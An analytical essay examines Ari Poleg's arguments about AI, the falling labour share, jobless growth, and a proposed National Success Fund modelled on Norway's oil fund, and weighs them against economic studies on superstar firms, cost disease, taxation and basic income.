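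This supports Poleg's advice to own something, but it also shows how hard the advice is to follow, because the employees received their shares through jobs that very few people can get.

### How superstar firms lower the labour share

Companies that spend little of their revenue on wages can reduce the labour share as they grow, without cutting anyone's pay. David Autor and four co-authors describe this mechanism in their 2020 paper, *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. The most productive firms win more of the market when customers can easily compare products, or when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. These firms earn large profits relative to their wage bills, so the labour share falls as they expand.

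The labour share can fall even if no firm reduces the proportion of its income that it pays to workers. For example, one firm generates $100 million in income and pays its workers $70 million, while another generates $100 million and pays $30 million. Together they pay out 50%. If $50 million of business moves from the first firm to the second and each keeps paying the same proportion, workers receive $35 million from the first and $45 million from the second, and the labour share drops to 40%.

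Autor and his co-authors found this pattern in American census data from 1982 to 2012. The labour share fell most in industries where sales became most concentrated. Most of the fall came from business shifting between firms, and the share hardly fell at the typical firm.

These results support Poleg's claim that large, productive companies shift income towards capital. The data end ten years before ChatGPT, so the results don't depend on AI. They also don't show that the shift happens because these companies have power over workers. A superstar firm may pay better than its rivals and still lower the labour share, as Anthropic could.

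### The missing white-collar jobs

If companies need fewer people, the effect should appear first in office work, where AI is most useful. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its earlier growth had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were hiring less rather than laying people off.

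The estimate extends the trend from 2005 to 2019, which would have produced about 33.4 million white-collar jobs instead of the actual 31.9 million. If growth had slowed by just 0.2 percentage points a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, almost a third of the gap would disappear. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT came out, so AI is unlikely to explain the first part of the decline.

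Comparing people with more and less exposure to AI is more informative. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, does this for new graduates, based on the kinds of work their degrees lead to. Employment among the most exposed was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13% lower, partly because they moved into worse-paid industries. The slump in technology hiring could explain some of this, since it would hit many of the same graduates. The paper found a drop in earnings, while the payroll records showed fewer jobs for young people but steady base pay. Graduates who can't get into a well-paid field may take a job in a worse-paid one, and comparing pay within each occupation would miss that loss.

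### Could AI be too busy for office work?

The jobless boom is hard to reconcile with Poleg's earlier forecast, in *AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job*, that scarce energy would leave much everyday work to people. He reasons there that a little more computing power could decide a war or a financial contest, so nobody will want to use it to sort emails. He adds that cheaper, older models won't change this, because they use energy that could go to something more important. He concludes that the more powerful AI becomes, the more work it leaves for humans, and calls this "Poleg's Paradox".

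The reasoning is sound as long as computing power stays scarce and its best uses never run out. Both conditions are doubtful, because companies can build more power stations and data centres, and extra computing power will eventually do little for missile defence. Current prices are mixed evidence. Anthropic pays heavily for short-term computing, which suggests scarcity, but lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Poleg wrote the essay with the help of two AI models, and he admits in a postscript that AI available to help with newsletters is also still available to take jobs.

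Even if he is right about the work, the pay may be low. Suppose a unit of computing power costs $1,000 and software needs a tenth of a unit to do an hour of a clerk's work. An employer would then pay the clerk up to $100 an hour. If better software needs only a thousandth of a unit, the most the employer will pay falls to $1. Scarcity protects wages by raising the price of computing, but more efficient software pushes them down.

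The economist Pascual Restrepo developed this idea into a full model in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work and that its supply keeps growing. In the model, computers eventually take over all bottleneck work, which is the work that must increase for the economy to keep growing. People may keep doing some of the other work. Their wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace them, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

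The labour share can fall that far without any cut in wages. If the entire workforce can do as much as one unit of computing power and the economy has nine units, workers produce a tenth of all output and receive a tenth of all income. Once there are 999 units, they receive a thousandth. They may earn what they earned before, but nearly all the growth has gone to whoever owns the computers.

Restrepo's model offers a way to reconcile what Poleg's two essays say about income. People could have plenty of work, as Poleg predicts in his 2025 essay, and still gain almost nothing from growth. But the essays still conflict on hiring. If human labour "becomes essential again", as he wrote in 2025, employers should want more of it, and the gap between output and jobs should stop widening.

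### Technology or employers' power

Poleg expects AI to make both pay and ownership more unequal, but inequality in pay and inequality in ownership could move in opposite directions. Emma Rockall, Marina Mendes Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli examined them separately in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper. They used household data and a model in which AI can take over some tasks and help with others.

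Earlier automation mostly replaced lower-paid workers, whereas AI can also do the work of well-paid professionals, which could reduce wage inequality. But AI may also make many of these professionals more productive, which could increase it. The effect on wealth inequality is clearer, because high earners own more shares and other assets and so gain when AI raises the return on capital. This effect grows when companies can choose how much AI to adopt, because replacing expensive workers saves the most money. If this is right, the case for owning assets is stronger than the case that a 10X class of highly paid professionals will emerge.

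The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with ties to trade unions, doubts that technology is the main problem. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argued there in 2024 that AI threatens workers because employers already have too much power over pay. When unions are weak and other jobs are scarce, workers can't insist on a share of the gains from new technology. In a 2021 study for the institute, Lawrence Mishel and Bivens attributed more than half of the gap that opened after 1979 between American productivity and typical pay to high unemployment, weaker collective bargaining and the way governments managed globalisation.

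*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment company Apollo, offers evidence that fits this view. It compares 321 occupations using records of what people do with Claude. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, but there was no noticeable fall for top earners. Edlich and Slok conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages rather than by cutting staff. However, low-paid workers had received unusually large raises during the labour shortages after the pandemic, so part of the slowdown may be a return to normal.

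Poleg and the institute agree that workers have lost power but disagree about why. He treats workers' rights largely as something owners conceded while they needed mass labour, while Bivens and Zipperer treat them as political choices that a government could make again. They would strengthen unions and keep unemployment low so that workers earn more in the first place. Low unemployment may not be enough when companies are barely hiring, since a worker without another offer has little bargaining power. Poleg would let earnings diverge and have the state share out the proceeds afterwards.

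## Taxing success and sharing the proceeds

Poleg worries that one group's success can make life harder for everyone else, and he wants the state to use some of the winners' money to prevent that. He doesn't object to large fortunes as such.

### How one group's success can hurt others

One reason Poleg gives in *It's Time for a National Success Fund* is cost disease. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed in the 1960s that orchestras and theatres kept getting more expensive to run, although their work had hardly changed. A string quartet still needs four players, but they can take other jobs, so their pay has to keep up with pay in industries that have become more productive.

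Suppose a factory worker makes ten chairs an hour, a violin teacher gives one lesson an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. The labour costs $2 per chair and $20 per lesson. If the factory worker learns to make 20 chairs an hour and earns $40, the labour still costs $2 per chair. The teacher will want about $40 too, so the price of a lesson doubles. Poleg sees the same effect in New York, where he blames finance and technology for helping to push up the cost of health care, childcare and education.

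The factory worker and the teacher can still buy a lesson with an hour's pay. Cost disease hurts people whose pay doesn't keep up, such as a shop assistant still earning $20. It also raises the pay of teachers and nurses, which can reduce inequality. But it occurs only if productive companies compete for workers. If AI companies need as few people as Poleg expects, they will do little to raise the pay of a hospital's accountants, so a jobless boom should weaken cost disease.

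Poleg compares the technology boom to what happened in the Netherlands after it began exporting natural gas in the 1960s. Foreign demand for the gas pushed up the Dutch currency, which made the country's other exports too expensive. Economists call this "Dutch disease". Poleg cites Doris Kwon and Olav Sorenson, who described a regional version caused by venture capital. Technology companies draw skilled people away from other employers and raise local costs, so those employers shrink or leave. Well-paid engineers also spend more in restaurants and on personal trainers. The region gains high-paid and low-paid jobs but loses middle-income ones.

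Poleg also thinks society "harvests" the ideas of brilliant people without doing enough to produce more such people. Underinvestment describes this better than his comparison to overgrazing. If a company pays for someone's education, a rival may hire that person, so each company leaves the cost to others. Since nobody knows who will have the next great idea, Poleg wants as many people as possible to have the health, education and security to try.

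A 2019 study of American inventors provides good evidence for this. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and their co-authors found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in early test scores explained less than a third of the gap.

In *Inequality and Abundance*, Poleg adds competition for things in short supply. He argues that someone who earns $500,000 in New York can still feel insecure because thousands of much richer people want the same homes, schools and doctors. To illustrate this, he cites a report that 13,000 of about 2 million American weddings in a year cost over $1 million, a share he put at 0.06%. The correct figures make his point stronger. The share is 0.65%, and if a third of these weddings took place in New York, as he guesses, the city would have more than 80 a week, not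 "a few dozen".

Rich neighbours don't always make homes more expensive, though. Suppose 110 households want 100 homes. The homes go to the highest bidders, at about the price the 101st-highest bidder would have paid. If the richest ten households become ten times richer but still want one home each, the price doesn't change. If each buys a second home, ten more households go without and the price rises. Twenty more homes would then be enough to meet everyone's demand.

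### Unequal production, more equal consumption

In *It's Time to Rethink Inequality*, Poleg distinguishes inequality of production (differences in how much value people create) from inequality of consumption (differences in access to housing, health care, education and other goods). He would let inequality of production grow, because highly productive people create more for the state to tax. If the winners' income rises from 100 to 200 and the tax rate stays at 40%, revenue rises from 40 to 80. He opposes propping up outdated industries just to keep people equally productive.

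Poleg would "tax such success hard" and spend more on public goods. He also hopes that technology will make the essentials plentiful, through cleaner energy, better medicine, personalized teaching and remote work that lets people live in cheaper places. Taxes alone wouldn't be enough. If 110 households were competing for 100 homes and the state gave each household another $10,000, the price would rise and ten households would still go without.

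But Poleg says little about why essentials are scarce. In New York and San Francisco, planning rules prevent a lot of building, and better technology doesn't change those rules. Some competition would also remain however much the economy grew, because only a tenth of schools can be in the top tenth, even if every school improves. More supply could make inequality much less harmful, but not "irrelevant", which is what Poleg hopes for.

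Poleg also worries that the winners will turn their money into political power. He wants government decisions to apply equally in all cases, so that there is less for a rich person to buy, and he wants an independent body to invest much of the tax revenue. But high taxes make exemptions more valuable, which gives rich people a stronger reason to influence the rules.

### The National Success Fund

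Poleg proposes that "America should treat innovation the way Norway treats oil". The state would encourage people to innovate, tax those who succeed and have an independent National Success Fund invest the proceeds for the long term. He wants everyone to have health care, up-to-date skills, housing where they want to live and a basic level of services, whatever their income. He acknowledges that the idea needs further development, and most of the practical details are missing.

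| Question | Norway's oil fund | National Success Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the money come from? | Taxes on oil and gas, and the state's own stakes in the industry | Taxes on innovation, with no tax base or rate given |
| Who invests it? | The central bank, under a mandate from the finance ministry | An independent public body, with no word on who appoints its managers |
| What does it invest in? | Foreign shares, bonds, property and renewable energy | People and new ideas, with no investment rules given |
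| How much can the government spend? | About 3% of the fund a year, on average | Not specified |
| Who chooses what to spend it on? | Parliament | Not specified |

Poleg writes that Norway's fund prevents the government from using more than 20% of oil revenues, but there is no such limit. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* (2022), all of the state's net cash flow from oil and gas goes into the fund, and parliament decides how much to take out. Over time, withdrawals should match the fund's expected return after inflation. The ministry estimated that return at 4% in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017.

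Poleg may have misread Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund in brief*, a page he quotes, which puts withdrawals at almost 20% of the government's *budget*. As a share of oil and gas revenue, they can be much larger. In *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the ministry planned to transfer 452 billion kroner from the fund, 87% of the 521 billion it expected from oil and gas that year.

Norway's rule also gives politicians some discretion over how much to spend. The government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, for 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget deal the following month added 7.4 billion, according to its *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The IMF wants Norway to strengthen its fiscal framework because spending keeps growing and tends to rise in good times. The fund now pays for more than a quarter of the budget,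 so a long fall in share prices could force cuts to public services.

Norway's fund differs from Poleg's in two other ways. It invests only abroad, which protects against Dutch disease because less of the oil money pushes up the currency and wages at home. A fund that spent heavily on American health care and housing would add to the demand for nurses and builders. Norway also saves because its oil will run out. Innovation has no obvious end, so there is less reason to save the taxes on it. A state that expects the money to keep coming could spend it on schools now. Saving makes more sense if the AI boom is temporary, or if taxes on wages are likely to shrink later.

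### Can a state tax innovators like oil fields?

An oil field can't move, so Norway can tax oil profits at 78% and still find companies willing to drill. A software company can assign its code and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country such as Ireland, and some of its best-paid people can move as well. The United States has the advantage of taxing its citizens wherever they live, but it can't tax a company that a foreign founder starts somewhere else.

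High taxes on success can also discourage risky investment if investors can't deduct their losses. Suppose an investor puts $1,000 into each of 20 startups. Nineteen fail and one returns $30,000, for an overall profit of $10,000. A 50% tax on the winner's $29,000 gain would take $14,500 and leave the investor with a $4,500 loss. If the investor can deduct the $19,000 lost on the other startups, the tax falls to $5,000 and the investor still makes $5,000. American investors can already deduct such losses from their gains, but founders can't deduct years of low pay. Norway goes further by refunding much of oil companies' losses.

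Taxing profits would currently bring in nothing from Anthropic, which made an operating loss in its latest quarter. Taking shares avoids this problem. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would give the public half the equity in the biggest AI companies, according to *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026). At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, half the company would be worth $750 billion. Norway's approach is closer to this than Poleg suggests, because the ministry expected 46% of the state's oil and gas revenue in 2026 to come from sources other than taxes, mainly the state's stakes in the industry.

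But Sanders's plan fits badly with Poleg's wish to limit arbitrary government power. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* explains, with approval, that the public fund would get seats on the companies' boards and could block their decisions. Norway's fund owns almost 1.5% of the world's listed shares, spread over about 7,200 companies, so it has much less influence over any one company than Sanders's fund would.

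The right policy also depends on why a company is successful. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, use a model in which a monopoly restricts the use of AI and so delays its benefits. They find that the best taxes and regulations depend on whether AI producers compete. Poleg would tax success hard in either case. If a company is profitable because it has no serious rivals, more competition could lower prices for everyone and reduce the need for a fund to share the profits.

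### How far the money would go

If a National Success Fund received $100 billion in taxes every year for ten years, it would hold $1 trillion, ignoring investment returns. Spending 3% of that a year would provide $30 billion, or about $88 for each of some 340 million US residents. With a 4% annual return after inflation, the fund would reach about $1.2 trillion, and spending 3% would provide about $106 each.

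A universal cash payment would cost far more. *Money For Nothing*, an essay critical of the idea, puts the number of American adults at about 270 million.

| Use of the money | Cost per year | Amount per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of a $1 trillion fund | $30 billion | $88 per resident |
| The same taxes, spent immediately | $100 billion | $294 per resident |
| $1,000 a month for a tenth of adults | $324 billion | $12,000 per recipient |
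| $1,000 a month for every adult | $3.24 trillion | $12,000 per adult |

The universal payment would cost 108 times what the fund could spend. Financing it at 3% a year would take a fund of $108 trillion. The net cost would be smaller, because many people would pay some or all of the money back in higher taxes. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no better or worse off. But the state would still have to raise those taxes.

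Norway can do much more because it has a huge fund and only about 5.6 million people. It plans to spend about 108,000 kroner per resident from the fund in 2027, or roughly $10,000. An American fund of the size above could still pay for something useful, but $30 billion is only about 3% of what the country spends on public schools.

### Does Poleg support a basic income?

Poleg takes no clear position on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without a work requirement or means test. In *Universal Basic Leisure*, a written conversation with ChatGPT from 2023, he predicts that people will be paid to live as they please because their choices and conversations produce information that guides the economy. He distinguishes these payments from both charity and UBI.

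He makes the same distinction in *Intelligence and Leisure-as-Work*, also from 2023, where the valuable information includes facial expressions and heart rates. In *Impossibly Useless*, he lists government UBI among several new safety nets without arguing for or against it. His fund proposal calls for basic services and doesn't mention cash payments.

Payments for data would probably be small for most people. In *Universal Basic Leisure*, Poleg quotes the investor Nat Friedman, who had heard rumours that Google was spending $1 billion a year on new training data. Shared among all American adults, that would be less than $4 each. Friedman also argued that AI companies pay extra for experts' work because average web text adds little. Income from data could therefore be as skewed as income from songs.

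Poleg doubts that a life of paid leisure would reduce innovation, because he thinks the few people who make important discoveries would keep working anyway. If so, high taxes shouldn't discourage them much either, though their investors may be more easily deterred.

### Cash, services or ownership

The best American evidence on cash payments comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund. From 2020 to 2023 it gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and her co-authors reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced recipients' yearly income, not counting the transfers, by about $1,500. Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less a week, and the share of them in the labour force fell by two percentage points.

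Recipients therefore kept most of the benefit. They received $11,400 a year more than the comparison group and earned $1,500 less, which left them $9,900 ahead. They used much of the extra time for leisure, and they didn't find better jobs. They became more interested in starting businesses, but the number who did so didn't clearly increase. This is disappointing for Poleg, who hopes that basic security will encourage people to take risks and try new things. However, recipients knew the money would stop after three years, which may be too short a time to give up a career for an idea.

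The study also can't show what would happen if everyone received the money. Paying a thousand people scattered over two states doesn't push up rents, but paying 270 million might, especially where homes are scarce. Alaska offers a better test, because it has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, although more people worked part-time. Residents spend some of the money locally, which creates jobs and may offset any reduction in work. But the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, so it is weak evidence of what $12,000 a year would do.

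Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, would give cash only to people who need it. In a debate that Varoufakis (2021) published as *Is Universal Basic Income a good idea?*, Acemoglu called UBI flawed and asked for a better-designed safety net. Paying $1,000 a month to the poorest tenth of adults would cost a tenth as much as paying everyone. But people lose the benefit as they earn more, which can make extra work hardly worthwhile.

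Acemoglu also wants to stop the tax system from favouring machines over people. He, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. Narrowing that gap would give companies less reason to automate work that people do almost as well. Poleg would rather let companies automate and tax the winners afterwards.

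Public services are closer to what Poleg has in mind. Project Syndicate's *Why UBI?* summarizes the economist Lena Lavinas's warning that a basic income needs to come with essential services that people don't have to buy on the market. Cost disease supports her view, since a fixed payment buys fewer doctor's visits as medical wages rise. But the state has to pay those higher wages too, so free services protect patients from the cost without making care cheaper to provide.

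Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, would share the gains as free time. He points out that 40% unemployment and a three-day week involve the same number of working hours (Lichtenberg, 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*). Yearly working hours in America have fallen by about 40% since 1870 without mass unemployment. Tabarrok proposes an "AI dividend" of more public holidays. Hourly pay would have to rise by two-thirds, however, for a three-day week to pay as much as five days do now. Lichtenberg found that employers were using the time AI saves to get more work done rather than to send people home early.

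Shared ownership would give people some of the income that now goes to capital. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for it in *Why UBI won't save us from AI*, an Asterisk Magazine panel discussion. She worried that people who live on government payments would have little power to prevent cuts. One model she likes is the American programme that puts $1,000 into an investment account for every child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 5% return after inflation, that grows to about $2,400 by age 18, so the deposits would have to be much larger to replace a wage.

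Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, argued in a paper with Megan Juelfs that if wages fell sharply, people would need income from widely shared capital or from public benefits. With Lee Lockwood, he has also considered how the state could pay for those benefits. As revenue from wage taxes shrinks, it could rely more on consumption taxes. If AI systems eventually used most of the economy's output to expand themselves, human consumption would be too small to tax, and the state would have to tax the AI systems directly. Taxing them heavily early on would slow their growth and leave less to tax later.

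Ownership through a public fund isn't completely safe from politicians either. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI*, which considers a future in which AI can do most human work, compares proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital itself, not just the income from it. Alaskans receive income from their state's fund but can't sell a share of it. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a state budget deficit, the governor cut their dividend by about half.
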